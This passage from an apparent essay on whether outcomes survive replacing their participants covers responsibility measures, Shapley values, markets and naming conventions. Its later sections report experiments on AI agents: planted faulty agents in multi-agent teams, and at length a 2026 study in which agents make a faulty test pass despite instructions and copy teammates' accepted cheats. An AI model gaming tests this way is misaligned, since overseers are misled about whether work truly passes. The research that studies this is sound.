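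Castellini and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the default action can be a problem. One solution, called aristocrat utility, subtracts the average outcome over the actions the agent might have taken from the actual outcome. If a laboratory had a 90 percent chance of releasing and all the others released, its score for "all five release" is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A laboratory that was certain to release scores 0, even though its release was decisive. This method compares the participant with itself on other occasions, which is useful for learning but not for deciding whether to dismiss anyone. Averaging instead over the substitutes' ways of deciding, and letting the others respond, gives p(0) − p(1), the single-swap case of the definition above.

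Wu and Gerstenberg's counterfactual replacement model is closer still. It calculates the probability that the outcome would have been different if a particular person had needed replacing. In their example, a village builds a ship with one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. There are three spare carpenters, three spare blacksmiths and one spare tailor. Suppose each spare is available half the time. If the carpenter had needed replacing, the probability that the ship would not have been built is 12.5 percent, because all three spare carpenters would have to be unavailable. For the tailor, it is 50 percent. The tailor was therefore much harder to replace, although all three people did equally necessary work. The model also connects replacement with removal, because a place stays empty when no spare is available.

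Any such calculation has to account for chance. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) presents a method for working out which of an AI agent's actions earned a reward. The alternatives imagined in this method keep whatever chance events the record of the actual run makes likely. Similarly, if a storm destroyed a harbour, one keeps the storm when imagining a different harbour master. This is the right procedure for a past event, but a forecast of how often a process will do harm should let chance events such as the weather vary.

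### Counting the swaps

When participants back one another up, everyone's difference reward is 0, no matter how many of them it would take to change the outcome. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a finer measure. In an election won 11 to 0, no single voter made a difference, yet it would be strange to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory. The paper therefore counts a voter as a cause if the result would depend on their vote under some arrangement of the other votes. The voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change for the result to depend on theirs.

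In the 11–0 election, five voters would have to switch sides, making the score 6–5, before any one of the other six became decisive. N is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. For someone who voted for the winner, the degree is 1/501 after a 1,001–0 victory and 1 after a 6–5 victory. Anyone who voted for the loser has a degree of 0.

If the pool consists of followers and swaps are the only permitted changes, four other laboratories must become followers before the fifth's identity decides whether all five release. N is therefore 4, and each laboratory has a degree of 1/5. If the pool consists of abstainers instead, the degree is also 1/5 for "at least one releases", but it is 1 for "all five release" because every laboratory is already decisive.

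In these examples the denominator is the number of simultaneous swaps needed to change the outcome, including the swap of the participant in question. The degree of responsibility is therefore the most natural of the formal measures for a replacement test, though it counts well-chosen swaps rather than typical ones. Replacing six of the eleven voters with determined opponents would overturn the result. If the six are instead replaced by people who vote by tossing a coin, the winner still has five certain votes and needs only one of the six coins, so the probability of victory is 63/64, or about 98 percent. It is 86 percent with eight such voters and 62 percent with ten.

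Chockler and Halpern describe a refinement of the underlying definition of causation that admits only allowable combinations of events, so that nobody can establish a cause with an absurd scenario. This restriction can take the replacement pool into account. If no laboratory that could realistically enter the market would abstain, a contingency in which they all abstain would not be allowable.

### The Shapley value

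The best-known way to divide credit within a group comes from cooperative game theory. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), a proposal for training teams of language models, uses it to divide a team's success or failure among its members. The Shapley value of a participant is the average difference that the participant makes on joining the others, taken over every order in which they could join:

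φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain participant i. There are n participants, s of them in S, and v(S) is the value of the outcome when only the members of S take part. The formula measures replacement if v(S) is instead the value of the outcome when the members of S stay and substitutes replace everyone else.

To calculate the Shapley values of the five laboratories, we start with followers in place of all five and no releases, then bring back the originals one at a time in random order. The first original to return triggers releases by all five, and the later ones add nothing. Each laboratory has a one in five chance of returning first, so its Shapley value is 1/5. If the replacements are abstainers instead, "all five release" becomes true only when the last original returns, and each laboratory has a one in five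 chance of being last, so its value is again 1/5.

| Substitutes | Outcome | Swaps needed to change it | Effect of one swap | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | All five release | 5 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Abstainers | All five release | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Abstainers | At least one releases | 5 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Laboratories like the originals | All five release | No number is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

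The Shapley value is thus the same for the most fragile case in the table as for cases that survive four swaps, because the values must add up to the difference between having all the original participants and having none, and identical participants must receive equal shares. These properties are good for dividing a bonus, but they make the Shapley value a poor test of robustness. It can still help when participants differ, since it shows who contributes most across all possible combinations.

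The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation, since five participants form 32 groups and thirty form more than a billion. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), another training method for teams of AI agents, approximates it by masking one agent at a time and recording how much the team's score falls. For the laboratories with followers, that kind of approximation would give each laboratory 0 where the exact value is 1/5, because it never tries several changes together. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) reports that difference rewards picked out the decisive turns in a team's work better than approximate Shapley values did. It recommends difference rewards as the default and the Shapley value where fairness matters most. To find out whether participants back one another up, one needs the outcome after one swap, after two, and so on, which the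 Shapley average hides.

### Substitutes that may do anything

Designers of distributed computer systems assume the most hostile pool possible. A faulty machine may crash or send different false messages to different machines. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group of n machines exchanging unsigned messages can guarantee agreement despite f arbitrarily faulty members only if n is at least 3f + 1.

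Three machines are therefore too few to tolerate one fault. Suppose machine C sends "attack" to A and "retreat" to B. When A and B exchange the orders they received, B reports that C sent "retreat". A now has two conflicting messages and can't tell whether C sent inconsistent orders or B misreported its order. With a fourth machine, the working machines can take a majority vote on the orders they received.

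Five laboratories trying to agree on a testing schedule by private message could withstand one such saboteur, and seven could withstand two. Eleven voters without a trusted official to count the votes could withstand three, because they would also have to agree on what the votes were. The 11–0 election survives five hostile swaps because it has such an official. The limit is higher if messages are signed or if faulty machines only fall silent.

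The bound is useful mainly for building a good process that withstands bad participants. It applies to guaranteed agreement through messages, so we can't infer from it how many swaps would stop a market or an arms race. "All five release" still holds when four of the five participants are followers, far more than the bound would suggest, because followers are predictable and nobody in the example is trying to reach an agreement.

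### Many small participants and a few large ones

When many participants of similar size each contribute a little to a total, replacing one of them can't change the total much. If a hundred firms each produce 1 percent of an industry's output, and a substitute produces 20 percent less than the firm it replaces, the industry's output falls by 0.2 percent. Replacing all of them at once with random substitutes also changes the total only a little, because substitutes that produce more partly offset those that produce less. If each substitute's output differs from the original's by about 10 percent in either direction, independently of the others, replacing all hundred firms changes the total by about 1 percent. For n equal firms, the change is about 10 percent divided by the square root of n, which is 0.01 percent for a million firms.

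This reasoning fails for real economies because firms are very unequal in size, as Xavier Gabaix showed in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011). If firms vary independently by the same percentage, the total varies by that percentage multiplied by the square root of the sum of their squared shares of the total. Suppose one firm has 30 percent of an industry and seventy others have 1 percent each. If each firm varies independently by 10 percent, the total varies by about 3.1 percent, three times as much as with a hundred equal firms, and nearly all of that variation comes from the large firm.

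Adding small firms hardly reduces the economy's fluctuations when firm sizes are extremely unequal. Firm sizes roughly follow a pattern in which the second-largest firm is half as big as the largest, the third-largest a third as big, and so on. Gabaix proved that the fluctuations are then inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of firms, rather than to its square root. Going from a thousand firms to a million divides the fluctuations by about 32 if the firms are equal but only by about 2 if they follow this pattern. Gabaix estimated that events specific to the hundred largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in the country's growth.

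These results concern random ups and downs, but the same arithmetic applies to independent draws from a replacement pool. They weaken the case for treating an economy as agent-agnostic merely because it has millions of participants, but they do not show that each large company is irreplaceable. If the largest company and its likely successor would both automate as soon as it was profitable, the company's position in the market matters a great deal, but which company holds it matters very little. The measures of responsibility are also sensitive to size. In an example from Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a voter who controls eight votes has a degree of responsibility of 1 for a victory, while another voter on the same side has a degree of 1/2.

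Authority can concentrate influence even among people of equal ability, because thousands act on one person's order. Sterelny (2016), in *Contingency and History*, compares robust and fragile courses of human history and identifies the rise of command-and-control institutions as an important source of contingency. An army's campaign may depend much more on who is in charge than the price of bread depends on any one baker, even though an army is a large group. Small participants can also be decisive near a threshold, as Huynh and colleagues' agents were in the last round. One therefore has to check that participants' contributions add up and average out before concluding from their large number that none of them matters.

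### What a pass explains

Philosophers of social science have worked out how passing a demanding version of the test helps explain an outcome. Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) uses the example of a rabbit eaten by a fox. With many foxes about, another would probably have eaten the rabbit if this one hadn't. The rabbit's straying within reach of this fox explains why this fox ate it at that moment, but the large number of foxes better explains why it was eaten instead of surviving.

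Garfinkel argues that an explanation always contrasts what happened with some alternative. In the replacement test, the description of the outcome determines that alternative, so the test can give different results for "the rabbit dies" and "this fox kills the rabbit" even when everyone agrees on the facts.

The rabbit example depends on the number of foxes, and strictly speaking it concerns removal, since no new fox takes the place of the one removed. Suppose a rabbit crosses the paths of ten foxes, each with an independent 30 percent chance of catching it. The rabbit has a 97 percent chance of dying, which falls to 96 percent if one fox is removed. With only two foxes, removing one lowers the risk from 51 to 30 percent, so the individual fox matters much more. Whether another fox would have caught the rabbit is therefore an empirical question, and the answer is less likely to be yes when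 there are fewer other foxes.

*Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a similar argument about people by Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. Suppose crime rises after unemployment does. One can explain this by listing the people who lost their jobs, became frustrated and broke the law, which shows how the actual world differs from other possible ones. But if those people's motives and opportunities had stayed the same, other people's would have changed, so crime would almost certainly have risen anyway. Explaining the crime by the rise in unemployment shows this pattern, which many possible worlds have in common.

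In *Explanatory Pluralism in Evolutionary Biology* (1996), Sterelny named the two kinds of explanation: actual-sequence explanations, which follow the particular events that led to an outcome, and robust-process explanations, which identify conditions that would have led to it by many different routes. An actual-sequence explanation of the First World War goes from the assassination in Sarajevo through the ultimatums and mobilisations of July 1914. On a robust-process explanation, alliances, armaments and rivalries would have produced a war even if the archduke had lived. Historians still dispute whether they would have. Settling that requires evidence about other crises, or about what the governments would have done in this one, rather than a more detailed description of the July crisis.

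Critch relates agent-agnostic processes to a similar idea from sociology, the field. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* defines a field as a social space in which surrounding processes explain what agents want and do. Critch thinks that the rules of interaction create fields and that fields give rise to agent-agnostic processes. Critch therefore treats avoiding harmful agent-agnostic processes as a problem of mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good result.

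*Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science* (List and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the most exact statement of when an explanation has to refer to the group. The social regularity must be robust to changes in its individual-level realization, meaning the particular attitudes and actions of the people who make it up. The paper treats a cause as whatever systematically makes a difference. If a social condition would have had the same effect even if individual attitudes had been different, then the social condition made the difference rather than those particular attitudes.

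Their example is the failure of the Copenhagen climate summit. There were very many parties with no common interest, and List and Spiekermann suggest that somewhat different people in the same situation would have failed too. This is an anecdote, and "somewhat different" doesn't specify who the replacements could be. Slightly different temperaments among the delegates would probably have changed nothing, but delegates whose governments all badly wanted a treaty might have reached one. List and Spiekermann could reasonably reply that the parties would then have had a common interest, so the social condition itself would have changed. But that reply requires deciding in advance which facts belong to the structure and which to the participants. Otherwise any swap that alters the outcome can count as a change of structure, and no process can fail the test.

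Passing the test also doesn't show why the outcome is robust. The 11–0 election result survives five hostile swaps because there are votes to spare, without any feedback. In the laboratory example, the outcome survives four followers because they react to their rivals. To tell spare capacity from a control loop, one has to disturb the process and see whether the other participants change what they do. The difference matters for prevention because enough swaps will exhaust spare capacity, while a loop may draw in every newcomer until somebody weakens it.

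### Replaceable participants are still causes

One might object that the test excuses the guilty. If five laboratories released dangerous systems and any substitute would have done the same, the test seems to imply that none of them caused the harm. On List and Spiekermann's view of causes as difference-makers, the particular individuals are indeed not part of the explanation.

A participant who could have been replaced can still be a cause in the ordinary sense. In a standard philosophical example, which Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Almost everybody thinks that Suzy broke the bottle. The formal definition agrees, because the bottle's breaking depends on Suzy's throw once we suppose that Billy didn't throw. Suzy's degree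 of responsibility is 1/2 rather than 1 because Billy was a substitute, while Billy's is 0 because his rock hit nothing.

In the last row of the table, each laboratory has a degree of responsibility of 0 when every substitute would behave just like the original. Those zeros measure the effect of having this occupant instead of another, as the replacement test does, so they are not a counterexample. Causal responsibility depends on what the occupant did, so finding out whether a laboratory's release caused harm requires comparing the release with not releasing. Under that comparison, each laboratory is fully decisive for "all five release", and anybody injured by its system was injured by that system and not by a hypothetical rival's.

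Moral responsibility requires more information than either. Chockler and Halpern leave intentions and alternative actions out of their measure, and define blame separately as the degree of responsibility one should have expected, given what one knew or ought to have known. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with the bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose one of five laboratories thinks it equally likely that it alone will release an untested system and that all five will. Its degree of blame for "at least one releases" is the average of 1 and 1/5, or 0.6, even if all five release.

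People take replaceability into account when they judge responsibility. In three experiments about building a ship, Wu and Gerstenberg varied the number of spare craftspeople and how likely they were to be available. Participants held a contributor less responsible when a replacement would have been easier to find. The ship always got built, so the experiments are evidence about credit more than blame. Each experiment also had a version about physical objects. In *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’*, Wu and Gerstenberg withdrew their statement that they had assigned participants to the two versions at random. They had put the first fifty in one and the next fifty in the other. This weakens comparisons between people and objects, but it matters less for the main result, which comes from comparing trials within each version.

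People consider more than replaceability when they assign responsibility. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, note that joint outcomes often have more causes than they need, which makes them difficult for any theory that equates responsibility with making a difference. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, report that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even when their contributions made no relevant difference. These findings don't settle how people ought to judge, but they do show that someone can accept the result of a replacement test without having to excuse anyone.

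Wu and Gerstenberg also point out that people use replacement as an excuse. They cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) in which more participants were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. A trader can reason that somebody else will make the deal if they don't. Each of the five laboratories could likewise say truthfully that a follower in its place would have released too. But that is true only because the other four were going to release. If followers had occupied all five places, none would have released.

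## Experiments that replace members of human groups and AI agent populations

In the example of the five laboratories, the substitutes' behavior is assumed. An experimenter can instead put real substitutes, whether people or AI agents, into a group and observe what happens. Most of these experiments concern harmless outcomes, such as the price of an imaginary good or the name for a picture, and few of the experimenters had agent-agnostic processes in mind. But they all had to decide who would join the group and what to measure afterwards, details that stories about the economy can leave vague.

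### Replacing one member at a time

A stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move. In 1961, the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used this illusion to start an arbitrary tradition and see how long it would last. Most members of the first group were confederates who secretly worked for the experimenters and announced exaggerated estimates of the movement. The real participants gave exaggerated estimates too. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the confederates at intervals with new participants, and once no confederates were left, they replaced earlier participants with new ones.

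The estimates gradually fell to normal levels, but they stayed too high for several replacements after the last confederate had left. By then, only participants who had joined as newcomers could pass the tradition on.

The tradition was therefore robust to a few replacements but not to many. If each newcomer adopts 80 percent of the exaggeration they hear from their predecessor, no single newcomer does much to end the tradition, but only 33 percent of the original exaggeration is left after five replacements, and 11 percent after ten.

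Jacobs and Campbell concluded that a tradition lasts only if it has some value of its own, because newcomers keep drifting back towards what they see for themselves. In 1971, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan introduced strategies for solving a task into groups with changing members. Successive generations passed on one effective strategy but quickly abandoned a more complicated one.

This suggests asking what newcomers gain by continuing a harmful practice. People gave the exaggerated estimates only because others did, whereas the companies in Critch's stories automate because it is profitable. As members are replaced, a habit that depends only on imitation should fade much faster than one that a control loop rewards.

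### Replacing every trader at once

After the 1987 stock market crash, many reports blamed computer trading programs. Shyam Sunder doubted this and designed a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. The course led to three markets with the same supply and demand but different traders, as he recounts in *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023).

Each market had six buyers and six sellers of an unnamed good. Buyers knew only what the good was worth to them, and sellers knew only what it would cost them to supply. Buyers could announce bids and sellers could announce asking prices, and a trade took place when a bid met an asking price. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86.

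When students traded, prices quickly settled in the low $80s. Sunder then had the students write programs to trade in their place. The programs had little in common with one another or with the way the students traded by hand. Prices started near $100 but soon settled in the predicted range, though with more ups and downs. Finally, Sunder and Dan Gode filled all 12 places with copies of a one-line program that had no memory and did not learn. As a seller, it asked a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and the good's value.

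Economists measure the performance of such a market by its allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders actually make. Efficiency was about 99 percent with the random programs, almost the same as with the students. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, concluded that efficiency in this kind of auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

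The result arises because the traders with the most to gain tend to get the deals, and anyone who misses a deal can try again. For example, if one buyer values the good at $150 and another at $90, and each bids a random amount up to that value, the first bids higher 70 percent of the time. Sunder reports that expected efficiency was still about 80 percent in a simplified model with an unlimited number of traders who ought not to trade.

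The random programs did follow one rule, never to trade at a loss. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that Gode and Sunder also tested programs without this rule, using five arrangements of supply and demand. Prices did not converge, and efficiency was lower than with the rule.

Gode and Sunder called the rule a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that it is a rule about how traders behave. A market can stop people from bidding money they don't have, but it can't stop someone with $200 from paying $150 for a good worth $90 to them, because only the buyer knows what the good is worth to them. Sunder still considers the rule almost indistinguishable from the limits that markets impose, but Gjerstad and Shachat have the better argument. The market stayed efficient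 when its participants were replaced by random traders who refuse losing deals, which is a much narrower pool than random traders in general. As with the Copenhagen summit, the conclusion depends on which facts one assigns to the structure and which to the participants.

Robustness also depends on how the outcome is described. Gjerstad and Shachat compared how widely prices varied within a trading period. The typical standard deviation was 8.53 with the random programs and 1.70 with people, so price stability was not robust to the replacement, although efficiency was. With programs that learned which offers others were likely to accept, the standard deviation was 1.74.

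*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that even the average price among random traders can miss the theoretical price by a predictable amount when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose there are more sellers than buyers, each seller has a cost of $50, and each buyer values the good at $150. Human sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to $50. Random sellers never ask for less than $50, so their errors can only raise the price, and the average is too high. The market could still be perfectly efficient, because every trade creates a gain of $100 whatever the price. Cliff's lecture slides *Market-Based Systems* (2008) explain that Gode and Sunder's random traders came close to the theoretical price because likely prices were spread evenly on both sides of it.

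The random traders also had many chances to correct a bad bid. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that avoiding losses is no longer enough for efficiency if traders cannot keep drawing new prices. Learning then greatly improves efficiency, although it slightly reduced efficiency when traders could redraw. Rules that allow many retries can therefore make participants' abilities look less important than they would be under other rules.

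Changing who trades in a market affects the traders more than it affects the market. Cliff describes a 2001 experiment at IBM in which people traded against two kinds of program. The programs earned 2 to 3 percent more than theory predicted for traders in their position, and the people earned 12 percent less.

The number of participants replaced also matters. Cliff also describes a tournament of more than 30 trading programs, won by a very simple one known as a sniper. The sniper mostly waits until other traders have brought bids and asking prices close together, then takes the deal. It does badly against copies of itself because it relies on others to make the offers. A market can work with one sniper, but if every trader is a sniper, they all wait for someone else to make offers, like five laboratories that are all waiting for a rival to go first.

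### How many members it takes to overturn a convention

Conventions have a control loop that the exaggerated estimates lacked, because each person benefits from doing what others do. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how much disruption such a loop can absorb in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and named a picture of a face. They earned money if both chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on a single name. Confederates then started using a different name and never gave it up.

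In the five groups where confederates made up 21 percent or less of the members, an average of 6 percent of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the others had adopted it. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people remember their most recent encounters, about 12 in this experiment, and use whichever name would have earned them the most. If confederates make up 15 percent of a group and everyone else uses the old name, a person has about a 0.07 percent chance of having heard the new name in at least seven of their last 12 encounters. With 25 percent confederates, the chance is 1.4 percent, about twenty times higher. Each person who switches makes others more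 likely to switch. Below the threshold, the few who switch meet mostly users of the old name and switch back, as they did in the experiment, while above it people switch to the new name faster than they switch back.

Slightly larger minorities could thus overturn a convention that was robust to small ones, and an average over all ten groups would have hidden this difference. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 percent to be a universal threshold. Their model gives a higher threshold when people have longer memories, and earlier estimates ranged from 10 percent in simulations to 40 percent in observational studies of women in corporate leadership.

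Small groups also make individuals look powerful, because one person is 4 percent of a group of 25. In the model, the threshold for large populations is about 24.3 percent, so overturning a convention among a million people would take about 243,000 committed members. The confederates were also unusual replacements because they ignored the payments. Ordinary newcomers who wanted to earn money would presumably have learned the local name, so a group could probably keep its convention while gradually replacing all its members.

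Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with agents based on large language models. Each population consisted of copies of one model, usually 24, and each agent usually remembered its last five encounters. Agents gained 100 points when their choices matched and lost 50 when they did not. Their instructions did not mention that they belonged to a population. All four models tested formed conventions, and populations of up to 200 agents did so at about the same speed as smaller ones.

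When agents could choose only between the letters Q and M, populations tended to settle on M. Ashery and colleagues then started populations with a consensus on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other.

| Model | Agents in the population | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
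| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The Llama 3 agents had shorter memories and fewer trials, so that row is not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, the thresholds depend on the model and the existing convention, and they vary far too much for a rule such as "a quarter of the members" to be useful. Among Llama 3.1 agents, a consensus on Q collapsed by itself, while a consensus on M withstood minorities of more than a third.

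Tests of individual agents would not have revealed the populations' tendency to settle on M, because agents with no previous encounters chose Q and M about equally often. Llama 3.1 agents developed a preference in response to mixed experiences. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, an agent chose Q only 45 percent of the time. These asymmetries accumulated until all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents had settled on M, compared with 26 of 40 populations of Claude agents.

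If every Llama 3.1 agent were replaced with a Claude agent, the population would therefore still form a convention, but that convention would be much less likely to be M. Ashery and colleagues left populations that mix different models to future work, so their results don't show what would happen if only some of the agents were replaced.

### One faulty agent in a team

Unlike members of a naming group, members of a working team usually have different roles. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six teams of two to five AI agents. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make inconspicuous mistakes or inserted mistakes directly into its messages. They measured how well the teams wrote code, solved mathematical problems, translated sentences and judged texts.

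Performance fell by an average of 23.7 percent in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5 percent in flat teams, where agents discuss the work as equals, and by 5.5 percent in hierarchical teams, where some agents discuss the work and another oversees them. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' smaller loss to the overseeing agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one.

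The task mattered about as much as the structure. Performance fell by 22.6 percent on coding but only 4.7 percent on translation, where a slightly worse sentence can still be acceptable. In a few cases, inserting mistakes improved a team's results.

The averages are weaker evidence about team structure than they appear, because the faulty agents held different positions. In the linear teams, the faulty agent wrote the code. In the hierarchical teams, it was a debater or a problem-solver, and never the judge or critic who gave the final answer. A faulty judge might have done far more damage. Camel, a flat team, had only two members, so making one faulty replaced half the team. The experiments also used old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may notice more mistakes.

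Huang and colleagues also tried to make the teams more robust by telling agents to challenge the messages they received and adding an inspector to review and correct them. These changes recovered up to 96.4 percent of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable teams. The inspector acts as a control loop for a beneficial process.

### Different AI models in the same position

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to a replacement test for a harmful process. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the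 faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code and, usually, whether an automatic check had accepted it. Vaid gave several models the same tasks and varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
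|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The spread of cheating was therefore fairly robust to replacing one OpenAI model with another, but not to putting Claude in the same position. Anthropic's models are not always safe substitutes, though. Vaid mentions another 2026 experiment, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

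One example had most of the effect of three, whereas overturning the naming conventions among people took about a quarter of the group. This is probably because a new name is useless until other people adopt it, but a cheat passes the test even if nobody else cheats. Practices that benefit a lone adopter should need fewer initial adopters than those that help only when others join in.

In one experiment, agents copied cheats even after an AI reviewer had rejected them. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat still gave these agents working code for passing the test.

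Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the round after the first cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. The share was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest.

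Filling a quarter of the places with honest agents did not prevent cheating from spreading, and the honest agents' effect depended on what they told the others as well as on how they behaved. When they also posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30 percent. Honest agents that posted no warnings may even have increased cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail with honest code, while none cheated when the record was empty.

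The large number of agents makes these results precise, but mostly for GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for 16,129 of the agents. Copies of a model are likely to make similar choices, so more copies add little evidence about how other models behave. All the tasks were also programming problems with one faulty test. Nobody has yet tried replacing a few agents in one of the large networks with Claude to see whether the cheating stops there.

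### When the founders stop mattering

A process can depend heavily on one participant at the start and hardly at all later. The confederates who started the exaggerated estimates were essential at first, but the tradition survived for a while without them. Vaid never removed the planted cheater from the networks, so those experiments don't test this directly, but their other results show several ways a founder can become unnecessary.

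If the agent that starts a harmful process is replaced, another agent may start it instead. In teams of four and 16 agents, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. If agents decided independently, the chance of at least one cheater would be 80 percent in a team of four and above 99 percent in a team of 16. The true figures are lower because agents working on the same problem probably make similar choices, but replacing whichever agent cheated first would still often achieve little.

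A change to the instructions had a much larger effect. The team instructions included a sentence saying the check would accept code that passed the visible tests. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence.

A founder's work can also remain after the founder is gone. In several experiments, the record contained code from an agent that had cheated in an earlier experiment but was no longer taking part. In one of these, all 84 agents that saw such code presented as a teammate's accepted work copied the cheat. Dismissing a cheater therefore does little good if others can still read its accepted work.

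Replacing the agents and clearing the record together was much more effective. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The habit seems to have been stored mainly in the agent's conversation and the shared record, so replacements that inherited neither mostly did not pick it up.

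Warnings also worked better early, before the record showed that the check had accepted a cheat. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 percent when it showed that the cheat had been accepted. Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying of the cheat from 96 to 68 percent.

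A convention sometimes continues to depend on the agents who established it. Among Llama 3 agents, six committed agents out of 48 were needed to replace M with Q, but a population that already agreed on Q kept it without any committed agents. The six could presumably have left after winning everyone over. Among Llama 3.1 agents, ten out of 24 could impose Q, but a population that agreed on Q soon returned to M by itself, so the ten would have had to stay. Both populations looked the same while the committed agents were present, and only removing those agents would have shown which convention could last without them.

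These groups lasted too briefly to show whether such dependence would return years later. The students' trading periods were four minutes long, and the agents in Vaid's networks worked on a problem for five rounds. The experimenters also chose every newcomer, whereas a company's board chooses its next chief executive and may look for someone who will continue as before. The board's choice could preserve a practice that random newcomers would gradually weaken, or end one quickly if the board wanted a reformer. No naming group could recruit members from a more successful group, vote to change the payments, or go bankrupt like a holdout in the Production Web.

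## What happened when leaders, workers and traffickers were removed

Researchers cannot remove presidents or drug traffickers at random, so they have to study people who left for other reasons. Most of these departures are misleading because the trend under study helped to cause them. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, cite evidence that coups are rarer when growth is high and that American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom. Similarly, a board may dismiss its chief executive after three terrible years. Because such years are unusual, the next three will probably be better whoever takes over, but the new executive will appear to have caused the improvement.

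Researchers can avoid this problem by studying exogenous departures, meaning departures whose causes are unrelated to the outcome. Deaths from heart attacks or plane crashes usually qualify. If growth changes more after such deaths than at other times, the leaders probably affected it.

### National leaders

Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They left out the 28 assassinations, which economic trouble might have provoked, and kept 57 deaths from illness or accident. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, ignoring the year of the death. As a check, they made the same comparison at dates five and six years earlier, when no leader had died, and found nothing unusual.

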